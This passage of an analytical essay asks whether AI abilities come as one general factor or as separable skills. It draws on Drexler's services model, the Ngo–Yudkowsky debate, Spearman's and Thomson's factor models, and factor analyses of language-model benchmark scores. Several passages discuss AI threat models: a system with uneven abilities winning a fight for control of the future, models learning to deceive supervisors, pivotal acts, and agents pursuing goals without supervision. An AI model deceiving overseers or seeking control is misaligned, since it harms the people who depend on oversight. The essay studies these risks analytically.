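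The engineer K. Eric Drexler described a more thoroughly task-based future in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected to picturing advanced AI as one rational mind pursuing its goals, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposed looking instead at how developers produce AI systems and what tasks those systems perform. *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines a service in his sense as a system that delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. A system that translates a contract by Friday would qualify, unlike one that tries to increase a company's profits forever. Together, many such services could automate most human work. Some might be agents, but as *Comprehensive AI Services* explains, agency is an optional capability in this model.

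Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an ancestor of today's chatbots. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, argues that he had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report had given its critic the impression that someone would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. Looking back after four years, Drexler thought that his abstract model still fitted, although language models had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated.

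He has a point, since companies do sell one model as a translator, a tutor and a programmer, each with limits on what it may do. But these limits apply to the product, and dividing work among services doesn't separate the capabilities of the model they share. The model behind the translation service can still write programs, and someone who obtained the model itself could use it for that.

### What chess engines and AlphaFold prove

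The best evidence that abilities can be separate comes from systems that have only one ability. When Ngo wrote out his case later in September 2021, he began with chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding. In each, a system had reached or passed human performance with far less generality than people had expected it to need.

Chess shows how large the gap between abilities can become. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the rating of Stockfish, a leading chess program, at about 3,700 on the Elo scale, compared with a human record of 2,882. A lead of *d* Elo points corresponds to odds of 10^(*d*/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win, so an 818-point lead makes Stockfish a favourite by about 111 to 1 over the highest-rated human player in history. Yet Stockfish can't plan anything away from the board. Similarly, AlphaFold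 2 predicts the shapes of proteins but can't run a laboratory.

Stockfish and AlphaFold show that superhuman performance at a difficult intellectual task doesn't always bring general planning ability with it. Yudkowsky didn't claim otherwise, and he said that his model of intelligence ruled out very little. The two systems also aren't evidence of what happens inside a general model. Stockfish works with chess positions and AlphaFold with data about proteins, so neither had a chance to learn to deceive a supervisor. A language model is trained on text about chess, proteins and deceit, so researchers have to study the language model itself to find out whether its abilities are separate.

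Both problems also have a clear test of success, because chess has rules and experimenters have measured the shapes of many proteins. Scientists have no such test for deciding which disease mechanism is worth ten years of work. And a list of problems that specialised systems solved leaves out those that general systems solved. Ngo expected the trend to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of research, but programming has since become one of the things that general language models do best.

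The Stockfish essay also describes positions that people judge better than the program does, such as an obvious draw in which White has extra pieces. Stockfish would still beat those people at chess. The essay concludes that AI could remain worse than people in some fields yet win a fight for control of the future. Uneven abilities are therefore reassuring only if the system can't work around its weaknesses.

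### Safe abilities and useful ones

Yudkowsky accepted that some abilities might arrive safely ahead of the rest, but he doubted that they would be useful enough. He thought survival would require someone to perform what he called a pivotal act, which meant using an early AI to stop others from building a catastrophic one. He told Ngo that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would turn to that at once. He would do the same for a pivotal act that required only pattern recognition, or only analyzing data from a particle collider that somebody else had run, but he knew of no such act. Soares hadn't found one that needed only shallow thinking either, though he encouraged people to keep looking.

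Ngo's candidate was alignment research, which he considered a particularly hard scientific problem. Yudkowsky thought it involved some science but otherwise had almost nothing in common with ordinary scientific work. He thought an AI that solved alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, both of which he considered more dangerous than designing molecular machines. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) also rejects the plan of building an expert AI researcher and having it solve alignment. It explains that the plan is appealing because AI research is narrower than the full range of work a general AI would do and offers fewer openings for attack.

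Yudkowsky's reply concerns what people could do with the gap, so science could still come first even if he was right. His reply also assumes that one decisive feat is necessary, whereas Ngo expected the first benefits to be spread more widely. Ngo thought early systems would create wealth and scientific advances, people would take the prospect of general AI much more seriously, and developers would collect a lot of data for training AI to follow instructions.

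### What depended on the training methods of 2021

In his forecast, Ngo assumed that some kinds of training would come long before others. Developers already trained models to predict text and could reward them for short, bounded tasks. He saw most of the danger in open-ended reinforcement learning, which rewards agents for achieving long-term goals in rich environments. He thought a disaster from such training was a long way off, because feedback on long-term goals is slow in the real world and realistic simulations are hard to build. Yudkowsky disagreed about the simulations, arguing that it is usually easier to set a hard problem than to solve it.

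Developers now deliberately train agents to persist. They reward them for finishing long programming jobs and other computer work, since customers will pay more for a system that completes a job than for one that needs constant help. Readers of Drexler noticed a similar incentive. Bounded services might meet all the needs of the productive economy, but a person who simply wants more money has a reason to buy an agent that will pursue it without supervision. Ngo's forgetful scientist is therefore a poor guide to current training. But most training tasks still have an end and a checkable result, so they are closer to his bounded tasks than to years of competition for power.

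The assumption that AI gets little training in social competition was already doubtful in 2021. Pretraining data includes sales letters, propaganda, negotiations and novels about betrayal, written by people who had evolved for social life. Ngo observed that AI, unlike chimpanzees, would learn from human culture from the start. This data gives a language model far more material on social competition to learn from than Stockfish had, though it doesn't provide practice at manipulating an opponent who fights back.

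Changes in AI training don't affect the first two steps of the argument, which concern human evolution, but they do change the conclusion of the later steps. If abilities that training rewards arrive before those it neglects, the methods of 2021 suggested that AIs would become brilliant researchers with little persistence. Current methods should produce persistence alongside skill at research and programming. AIs should now lag mainly in dealing with people who resist, where success is harder to check and practice is harder to arrange.

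## What a general factor is and what human test scores show

Ngo and Yudkowsky both argued from the history of human intelligence. Psychologists also have more than a century of test scores as evidence of how human abilities fit together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. This pattern is called the positive manifold, and Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call it the most replicated result in the study of intelligence. Minds of very different designs could produce the same scores, so the pattern supports the shared-ability view less strongly than it seems to.

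### Spearman's schoolchildren

In his 1904 paper *General Intelligence*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported experiments on 123 people, most of them children. At a village school in Berkshire, he measured how finely pupils could distinguish musical notes, shades of grey and weights, and compared the results with rankings of their intelligence. At a preparatory school, he compared the boys' sense of pitch with their musical talent and their standing in classics, French, English and mathematics.

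Every pair of these six measures correlated positively, from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for pitch and music. A correlation of 1 would mean that the boys' standings on two measures matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. Classics had the highest correlations with the other measures, followed by French, English and mathematics, and this order was nearly the same whichever measure Spearman compared them with. He concluded that all intellectual activities share one fundamental function, "or group of functions", and depend on it to different degrees.

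Spearman went further and claimed, on weaker evidence, that what the sensory tests had in common was also what the measures of intelligence had in common. In the village school, the two kinds of measure correlated at only 0.38 on average. Measurement error makes correlations look smaller than they are, so he corrected for it and got 1.01. No correlation can exceed 1, which suggests how rough the correction was with only twenty-four children.

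### The one-factor model

Spearman's explanation amounts to a simple model of each test score:

score on test *i* = loading*ᵢ* × *g* + specific part*ᵢ*

Here *g* is the general factor, a single number for each person, and the loading is how strongly a test depends on it. The specific part covers everything else, including luck on the day. If all scores are on the same standard scale and the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have pairwise correlations of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

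A researcher who sees only the correlations can work backwards. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.63 and dividing by 0.56 gives 0.81, the square of the first loading. But this is not yet a test of the model, because almost any three positive correlations yield a set of loadings in this way. With a fourth test, the model makes a prediction that could fail. If the fourth loading is 0.6, its correlations with the others are 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42, and three products have to be equal:

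0.72 × 0.42 = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

Spearman used equalities of this kind to look for a general factor, allowing for some error in real data.

Researchers now use two main methods to summarise a table of correlations. Principal component analysis finds the weighted total of the scores that varies most from person to person. It counts all the variation in the scores, including luck, and does not model their causes. Factor analysis models the correlations as the result of one or more unseen dimensions, and treats the rest of each test's variation as specific to that test. In the three-test example, the general factor accounts for 65 per cent of the variance (the average of the squared loadings), while the first principal component accounts for 76 per cent. The meaning of a reported percentage therefore depends on the method, and even three unrelated tests would give a first component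 with a third of the variance. Whenever all the correlations are positive, the first component gives every test a positive weight, whatever caused the correlations.

### The same correlations without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson, who became Spearman's most persistent critic, used dice to show that a table of correlations could pass Spearman's test with no general factor behind it. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, let each die stand for one element of ability. A pupil's score on an imaginary test was the total of the dice that belonged to it, and two tests correlated if they had dice in common:

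*r* = shared dice / √(dice in first test × dice in second test)

Thomson set up ten tests with 145 dice. One test used 20 dice and another 21, with 5 in common, so their correlation was 5/√420, or 0.244. Of the 145 dice, 109 belonged to one test each and the other 36 to several, but none to more than five. The correlations nevertheless differed by only 0.016 on average from those in a table built with a true general factor. Thomson estimated that telling the two tables apart would take scores from more than a thousand pupils. He and his students then threw 5,220 dice to produce marks for an imaginary class of 36, and the marks passed Spearman's test. Thomson wrote that, as far as the mathematics went, the existence of general ability was "an entirely open question".

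Thomson had chosen the overlaps between the tests himself, and a real mind might be unlikely to have such a convenient arrangement. In his later sampling model he left the overlaps to chance. Each test draws at random on some share, *p*, of a large pool of independent elements, and the expected correlation between two tests is √(*p*₁*p*₂). If the pool has 100 elements and two tests draw on 81 and 64 of them, they will have about 52 in common. Dividing this by √(81 × 64) = 72 gives a correlation of 0.72. A third test with a share of 0.49 correlates with the first two at 0.63 and 0.56. These three correlations are the same as before because each share is the square of the corresponding loading.

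About a quarter of the elements in this example belong to all three tests and so could look like a general ability, but this overlap disappears with smaller shares and more tests. If ten tests each draw on 30 per cent of a pool of a thousand elements, every pair will correlate at about 0.3, but the chance that even one element belongs to all ten is below 1 per cent. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a statistician's notebook entry, explains that such a model can match the correlations of a factor model as closely as you like, so you can't use correlations to tell the two models apart. It suggests that some other feature of the scores might distinguish them.

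Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman in *A Gaggle of g's*, objecting that Thomson merely cut general ability into pieces. Tredoux argues that every element in the pool can contribute to any test, so each is already a small general ability, and that the formula for the correlations is Spearman's in different notation. Tredoux also objects that Thomson's sampling model doesn't explain how a mind would divide a problem among its elements or combine the partial answers. Both are reasonable criticisms of the model as a theory of thinking.

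Whether test scores depend on one general ability or many separate elements still affects how much training on one task improves performance on another. Suppose two tests each draw on 30 elements chosen at random from 100, and training adds one point to every element the first test uses. The first score rises by 30 points. The second test shares about nine of those elements, so its score rises by about nine points. If both tests depended equally on a single general ability and the training had raised that ability, both scores would have risen by the same amount. The correlation between two tests before training therefore doesn't determine how much training on one will improve the other.

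Simple tasks are harder for Thomson's theory to explain. A task that draws on few elements should have a low loading, but Spearman estimated a loading of 0.94 for telling two notes apart among the preparatory-school boys, higher than his 0.86 for mathematics. His estimate depends on a small group and on his rough correction for errors. But Tredoux reports that Eysenck (1987) judged the sampling theory unlikely because of later results on reaction times and other elementary tasks.

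### Skills that help one another, and tests that share attention

A third explanation is that skills start out separate and become correlated because they help each other develop. A child who reads well picks up more words, and a child who knows more words finds reading easier. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) calls this mutualism and shows that it is enough to produce a positive manifold.

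Two skills are enough to see how it works. Let *K*₁ and *K*₂ be the levels that each skill would reach alone, and suppose that each also gains a fraction *m* of the other's level. The skills stop growing when

*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *m x*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *m x*₁

If *K*₁ and *K*₂ are both 10 and *m* is one half, both skills end at 20. Now suppose *K*₁ and *K*₂ vary from child to child by similar amounts but are independent of each other. The final skills will still correlate at 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), which is 0.8 when *m* is one half. No general ability caused this correlation, though improving one skill would improve the other. Someone who tested the children early, before the skills had helped each other much, would find a lower correlation and might wrongly expect the skills to stay separate.

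Kovacs and Conway's own theory, process overlap, is a modern relative of Thomson's. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) describes each test as drawing on several processes of executive attention, which people use in all kinds of tasks, and on other processes specific to its subject. A word puzzle and a test of rotating shapes might both require someone to ignore distractions, but only the puzzle requires a large vocabulary. In this theory, Burgoyne (2022) explains, all tests correlate because they draw on the same pool of general processes, and similar tests correlate more strongly because they also share specific ones.

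Process overlap theory is closer to the shared-ability view than Thomson's dice model is, because it includes processes that every kind of task can use. But two people with equally good attention could still differ greatly in their skill at chemistry and at persuasion.

*Measuring mental capacity* compares Spearman's model with Thomson's and finds them statistically indistinguishable, although they offer "radically different interpretations" of how the brain works. A strong general factor is therefore good evidence that scores go together, but it doesn't show why they do. The same is true of the general factors researchers have found in AI models.

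### How much the general factor explains

The general factor commonly accounts for about 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in broad sets of mental tests. The figure depends on the tests and on who takes them. The first principal component of Spearman's six measures accounts for about 68 per cent, partly because four of the measures were school subjects. Correlations tend to be weaker in a group with a narrow range of ability, which Spearman used to help explain why researchers at Columbia University had found almost no relation between their students' marks and laboratory tests.

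A general factor that explains 45 per cent of the variation in test scores makes a person's other scores easier to guess, but it still leaves a lot of room for uneven abilities, so a brilliant mathematician may be an unremarkable negotiator. If all the tests depend on the factor equally, any two will correlate at 0.45. People who score two standard deviations above average on one test, roughly the top 2 per cent, will then average only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean on another, roughly the top 18 per cent.

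Much of the remaining variance also has a pattern. Spearman found that two kinds of Latin exercise had something in common that they didn't share with French, even after he allowed for measurement error. Testa and Brandes (2024), in *On Charles Spearman's 1904 work*, credit the psychologist Thurstone with extending factor analysis from one common factor to several between the 1930s and the 1950s. Psychologists now usually describe abilities as a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as verbal skill, spatial skill, memory and processing speed below it, and narrower abilities under each of those. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide agreement on this hierarchy, and also that long-term forecasts based on general intelligence improve when specific abilities are added.

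### What brain injury adds

All these percentages describe differences between people, which are a poor guide to whether abilities can be separated within one mind. The lengths of people's left and right legs correlate almost perfectly, yet a person can lose one leg and keep the other. Two abilities can also depend on something that doesn't show up in differences between people. Running and playing chess both require a working heart, but if everyone in a group has an equally healthy one, their hearts explain none of the differences in how well they do either, and factor analysis will not detect the shared requirement. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) note in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that psychology has long treated the general mechanisms of thought and the differences between people as separate subjects.

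Brain injuries can show whether two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison for epilepsy removed part of the temporal lobe on each side. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he could still hold a conversation, repeat a short list of digits and score normally on an intelligence test. His case alone might only mean that lasting memory is easier to damage. Another patient, known as K.F., had the opposite problem after a head injury. He could repeat only one or two digits, yet he learned new material normally. Together the cases show that a person can lose either short-term or lasting memory and keep the other, however strongly the two correlate among healthy people.

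Studies of larger groups of patients give less clear results. McFarland's *Neuroscience and Individual Differences* describes two analyses by Gläscher and colleagues of how brain damage relates to scores on the Wechsler scale, a widely used set of intelligence tests. In 2009 they reported that damage in different places was associated with losses in different broad abilities. A year later, apparently using the same data, they controlled for the general factor, and the separate effects were no longer statistically significant. This fits both a single general ability that many injuries weaken and a sampling model in which each damaged region holds elements that many tests use. Controlling for the general factor can also hide a real selective effect if an injury damages several abilities together.

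Rabaglia and Marcus (2010), in *Neural reuse and human individual differences*, see the positive manifold as support for the idea that the brain uses the same parts for many different tasks. If so, abilities can be partly shared and partly separable. Damage to one part would weaken every skill that depends on it, perhaps including some that seem unrelated, but would not affect the others.

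## One factor or several in AI benchmark scores

Researchers have applied the psychologists' methods to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. As with human tests, nearly all benchmarks correlate positively, and one dimension usually accounts for more of the variance than it does in people. But AI models differ from Spearman's schoolchildren in ways that could produce this pattern without any shared ability. Developers build each model to beat its predecessors, and they often know which tests it will face.

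### From three factors to one

Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one dominant factor in the scores of 591 models on twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. They started with 3,862 models from a public repository and kept only those they judged distinct. Many of the others were near-copies, because anyone can download an open model, adjust it a little and upload the result. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance.

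Ilić and Gignac left open whether this factor was intelligence or only achievement. A pupil who has studied every subject for years will do well in most exams without being unusually clever, and a language model has been trained on far more text than any pupil has read. Models with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored higher on the general factor, although the benefit shrank as models grew.

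The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them, so two researchers could report different numbers from the same scores. Kaiser's rule keeps every dimension that accounts for more variance than a single average test. Parallel analysis, which is usually stricter, keeps a dimension only if it is larger than the corresponding dimension in random data of the same size. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, notes that Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, using Kaiser's rule and a target for the total variance explained.

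### Agreement between benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the correlations between the benchmarks in its database. The median correlation is 0.73. It is only modestly higher for benchmarks in the same category (0.79) than for benchmarks in different ones (0.68). If mathematics and coding were separate skills, two coding benchmarks should correlate much more closely with each other than with a mathematics benchmark.

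Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. The database includes the time horizons that METR, an AI testing organisation, has measured for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any sensible test would rank those two the same way. The correlations also rest on few observations, since two benchmarks need only five models in common for a correlation to be calculated.

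This agreement led Epoch AI to create the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The median correlation between the index and its component benchmarks is 0.90, and the lowest is 0.46. High correlations are partly guaranteed because the index is built from these benchmarks.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham uses principal component analysis to look for further dimensions in the data behind the index. The first component accounts for about half of the variance and gives similar positive weights to very different tests, such as graduate-level science questions (0.30) and repairing real software (0.23). Most models lack scores on some tests, so Burnham estimates each missing score from the five most similar models, which may increase the apparent agreement between tests.

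The second component is only just larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weights to operating a computer and doing simulated office work, and negative weights to understanding video and solving very hard mathematics problems. A colleague recognised the pattern as "Claude", Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI.

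This doesn't mean that Claude models were bad at mathematics. The first component gives every test a positive weight, so the second, which has to be unrelated to the first, must give some tests negative weights. A model that scores high on the second component is worse at hard mathematics than its general level suggests, but it may still be better at it than most other models.

Burnham sees the second component as slight evidence that abilities come separately. Anthropic concentrated on agents that write code, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. But the component is small, and a developer could produce this pattern by adding some specialised training to a strong shared ability.

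### Removing the effects of size and time

Larger models tend to do better at everything, so size alone might produce a general factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this on 4,395 open models, using 19 sets of short puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The puzzles range from recognising sarcasm to keeping track of objects that people swap. The average correlation between puzzle sets was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's size and correlated the prediction errors, and the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the agreement, but most of it remains. The sample is also less varied than the number of models suggests, because they share only 64 architectures.

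Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. In an ordinary factor analysis, the dominant factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tests shared. In a model that took account of size, the largest factor accounted for only 41 per cent. But Kearns had also rescaled the scores for this second model to allow for guessing and for the tendency of accuracy to rise in an S-shaped curve. Rescaling without any information about size gave the same 41 per cent, so the fall is not evidence that size explains the factor. Zhu found that a similar rescaling of a different set of scores increased the first factor's share to 92 per cent. Because these percentages depend so much on method, they are weak evidence for shared ability when high or for separable skills when low.

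Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, so researchers who study those models use the release date instead. Time can create a correlation by itself, just as a shared budget can. If two otherwise unrelated abilities each correlate with release date at 0.8, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. To remove this effect, researchers predict each score from the date and keep only the difference between the actual score and the prediction. For tests 1 and 2 and date *d*, the correlation that remains is

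*r* = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁*d* *r*₂*d*) / √((1 − *r*₁*d*²)(1 − *r*₂*d*²))

For example, two tests that correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.7 with release date still correlate at about 0.61 after the adjustment for release date. In the example of the two unrelated abilities, the correlation falls to zero.

Krakauer made this adjustment for 19 models and five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate science. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. Among models of the same age, those that are good at one of these subjects still tend to be good at the others, so the fact that newer models are better only partly explains the correlations.

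He also argues that the general factor has weakened as models have become more specialised. Using four benchmarks, he found that the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80 per cent among seven from the following six months. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, came next. Among the four models from this period, the share was 64 per cent.

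Four models are too few to support this. If their scores on four unrelated tests were random, the first component would still explain between half and two thirds of the variance on average, because four models can differ in at most three independent ways. The 64 per cent is therefore about what chance would produce. Models from a short period also differ less in overall level, and some older benchmarks had become so easy that the remaining differences between strong models were small. When Krakauer instead added models one by one to a growing sample, the first component always explained more than 90 per cent of the variance. He accepts that his data can't confirm a second factor.

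### A larger test with hypotheses fixed beforehand

Zhu used a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on all models itself. A snapshot from 6 July 2026 contained 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Of these, 421 had enough scores to enter the study, which covered twelve benchmarks. Eight tested academic knowledge, scientific programming, and the ability to handle long documents and follow instructions. The other four, which Zhu calls economic, imitated paid work such as professional assignments and banking procedures. The main results come from the only 96 configurations with scores on all twelve.

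Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and their thresholds in advance to avoid choosing a method after seeing the results. According to file records, Zhu saved this plan 59 minutes before capturing the data, but deposited it publicly only later. Zhu acknowledges that this is weaker evidence than registering the plan in advance.

The first hypothesis was that one factor would account for more than half of the common variance, which is the variance the benchmarks share. It accounted for 74.5 per cent, or about 65 per cent of all the variance in the scores. Zhu had to extract three factors to calculate the first figure, because a single factor would account for all the common variance by definition. Parallel analysis supported keeping only one factor.

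The second hypothesis concerned release date, which accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Adjusting for it reduced the factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. This drop of 14.9 percentage points narrowly missed the 15-point threshold, but the miss is unimportant because the 95 per cent interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. With one row for each underlying model instead of one for each configuration, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu had also based the threshold on a misreading of the fall from 72 to 41 per cent that Kearns reported, and kept it after discovering the mistake.

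Zhu then tested whether the four economic benchmarks would form their own factor after the adjustment for date. By the rule in the plan they did not, because parallel analysis again kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four benchmarks loaded on the same one. But two pairs of the three factors correlated at about 0.7, so the factors look more like variations on one dimension than separate abilities.

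Zhu tested the last hypothesis, about prediction, by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or each model's position on three factors. Zhu re-estimated the factors each round so that the hidden scores could not influence the prediction. The average explained 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81 per cent. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.019 to 0.055.

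The three factors also improved predictions for most of the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information is not specific to paid work. The improvement appeared with two linear methods, which multiply each factor by a weight and add up the results. With two methods that use decision trees, the three factors predicted worse than the average alone. The linear methods predicted better overall, which is a reason to trust their result more, but 96 configurations is a small sample for this comparison.

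The success of the simple average matters more for the dispute. If you know a model's scores on eleven of these benchmarks, you can make a good guess at the twelfth, as the shared-ability view predicts. But the test was fairly easy, because similar benchmarks remained among the predictors. When Zhu hid one benchmark of work in a computer terminal, another was still included, and the same was true of the two customer service benchmarks. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks together would have been a harder test.

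Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a single factor, which explained 75 per cent of the total variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. These scores came from Artificial Analysis too, so neither study independently confirms the other.

### The deep world and the contingent world

Burnham describes two possible reasons for a strong first dimension, one an extreme form of the shared-ability view and the other an extreme form of the separable-skills view. In a "deep" world, developers can only raise the one underlying ability. In a "contingent" world, improving each ability takes completely different work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things, so all the scores rise.

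Benchmark scores would look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds, just as Thomson's sampling model produces the same correlations as a general factor. Adjusting for release date doesn't show which world we are in. In the deep world, newer models have more of the one ability, so the adjustment removes part of what researchers are looking for. In the contingent world, some of the correlation would survive the adjustment, because richer companies can spend more on every ability in any given month. Krakauer and Zhu found a general factor that shrinks after the adjustment but doesn't vanish, which is what we would expect in either world.

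In the contingent world, Burnham writes, every point of improvement on every benchmark "must be paid for". Models would keep improving in every area as long as investment continued, but an ability that nobody paid for would not improve. In the deep world, that ability would improve along with the others. Companies now spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which suggests that they don't expect general progress to be enough. But they might buy the same material in a deep world if training on one industry's tasks also improved performance on other industries' tasks.

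Burnham proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that models have not seen in training, then checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. He mentions two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the best-known unusual tests will tend to be ones that models fail.

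### Tests that models had not prepared for

Haznitrama and colleagues tried something close to this by adapting three psychological tests. In one, the test-taker has to find hidden tokens without searching the same box twice. In another, the test-taker sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. In the third, the test-taker picks the missing pattern in a grid. Across ten models, the average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks.

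The exception was the picture version of the pattern test, which had almost no correlation with the standard benchmarks (0.09), although ten models are too few to be confident of that. Some models described features that were not in the picture, so part of the weakness was in seeing rather than reasoning. Unlike the models, people found the text version harder, solving about 44 per cent of those puzzles compared with about 81 per cent of the picture puzzles.

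ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives a more dramatic example. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the best score of any leading model at 0.5 per cent, although these models were excellent at programming and mathematics. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, according to the foundation's report *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

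The March result counts against the simplest form of the deep world, in which a model's general level determines how well it does on any task. People find the games easy and graduate science questions much harder, so whatever makes the games hard for models is not the kind of difficulty that separates experts from everyone else. This weakens one possible defense of the deep world, that models were improving at such games all along but the test was too hard to show it. The defense relies on the fact that a model's score on a hard test stays near zero until its ability approaches the level the test requires, and then climbs quickly.

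The rise by September doesn't show that general progress improved this ability along with the others. Once the benchmark was public, every developer knew what kind of game it contained and could build similar ones to train their models on. There is no public information on how much of the improvement came from such training. ARC-AGI-3 was a good version of Burnham's test when it appeared, but it became a worse one as soon as companies began competing on it. The rise does show that developers can close a very large gap between abilities within six months when they want to.

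The software around the model also affects the score. On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The two scores differ by 37 points, though the model was the same. Some of the apparent gap in March may therefore have come from poor elicitation, but nobody can say how much without rerunning the older models with better tools.

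### How people change the number of dimensions

A later version of the ECI has four axes instead of one, partly because its builders wanted to put people on the same scale as models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate science questions. Many models do the reverse. A single scale can't rank people above models on the first kind of test and below them on the second.

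In this version, every person or model has four abilities, and each benchmark has its own weight for each ability. The expected score depends on the weighted sum of the abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks done by agents, and older question-answering tests. This version predicted held-out scores better than a version with only one ability.

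The data do not establish that there are exactly four abilities. The table of scores was 94 per cent empty, and the calculation settled on one set of axes only after the researchers added assumptions. They assumed, for example, that experts are at least as good as average adults at everything and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even with these assumptions, four out of ten runs placed the human groups differently on the practical tasks.

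The exercise does show that the number of dimensions depends on who takes the tests. Language models have similar architectures and learn from much the same text, so they tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses. One dimension can therefore describe the differences between them quite well, even if each model has many separate skills. Adding test-takers who developed differently, such as people, makes some of those skills appear as separate dimensions.

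### What the tests leave out

A general factor can only describe the abilities that a set of tests covers. The main studies cover the following.

| Study | What the tests cover | Nearest thing to persuasion, deception or strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | Reasoning, mathematics, reading, specialist knowledge | None |
| Kearns | Short puzzles in language and logic | Recognising sarcasm; a logic puzzle about who is lying |
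| Krakauer | General knowledge, mathematics, programming, science | None |
| Epoch AI | Mathematics, science, programming, computer use, office work, games | Planning in games, including one about building factories |
| Zhu | Science, programming, long documents, instructions, paid work | Serving a simulated customer |

None of these studies tests models on persuasion, on deception, or on strategy against capable human opponents, so they do not show whether the general factor extends to the abilities in dispute. They support the narrower claim that models which are better at science and mathematics also tend to be better at programming and many kinds of office work.

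Of Zhu's benchmarks, the two on customer service come closest to testing how models deal with people, and their results are mixed. When Zhu grouped the benchmarks by how well their scores agreed, the older of the two stood apart from the main group, while the newer one, about banking, fell inside it. Both require the model to follow company policy and help a customer who mostly wants to cooperate, so a model could do this perfectly and still be unable to talk anyone into a bad decision.

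Adding a single persuasion test would not settle the question. If nine tests of science and programming all correlated with one another at 0.8, and a tenth, of persuasion, correlated with none of them, the first component would still explain 74 per cent of the variance in all ten. Parallel analysis would keep only that factor, because the persuasion test's component would explain no more variance than one from random data. A researcher relying only on those two results would report a strong general factor, even though persuasion was completely separate.

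With three persuasion tests that correlate with one another at 0.8, the first component's share would fall to 62 per cent and a large second component would appear, making the separation visible. Researchers would therefore need several good tests of persuasion to find out whether it belongs to the general factor. They would also need some models whose developers had neglected persuasion, because otherwise any correlation might again come from release dates and budgets.

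## What happens when one ability is trained or removed

Burnham's deep and contingent worlds produce much the same benchmark scores, so researchers have to intervene to tell them apart. They can train a model on one kind of task and test it on others, keep a subject out of its training data, or alter its internal weights and see which scores fall. The effects should spread widely if abilities are shared, and stay close to the changed ability if they are separable.

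### How separate skills can produce smooth progress

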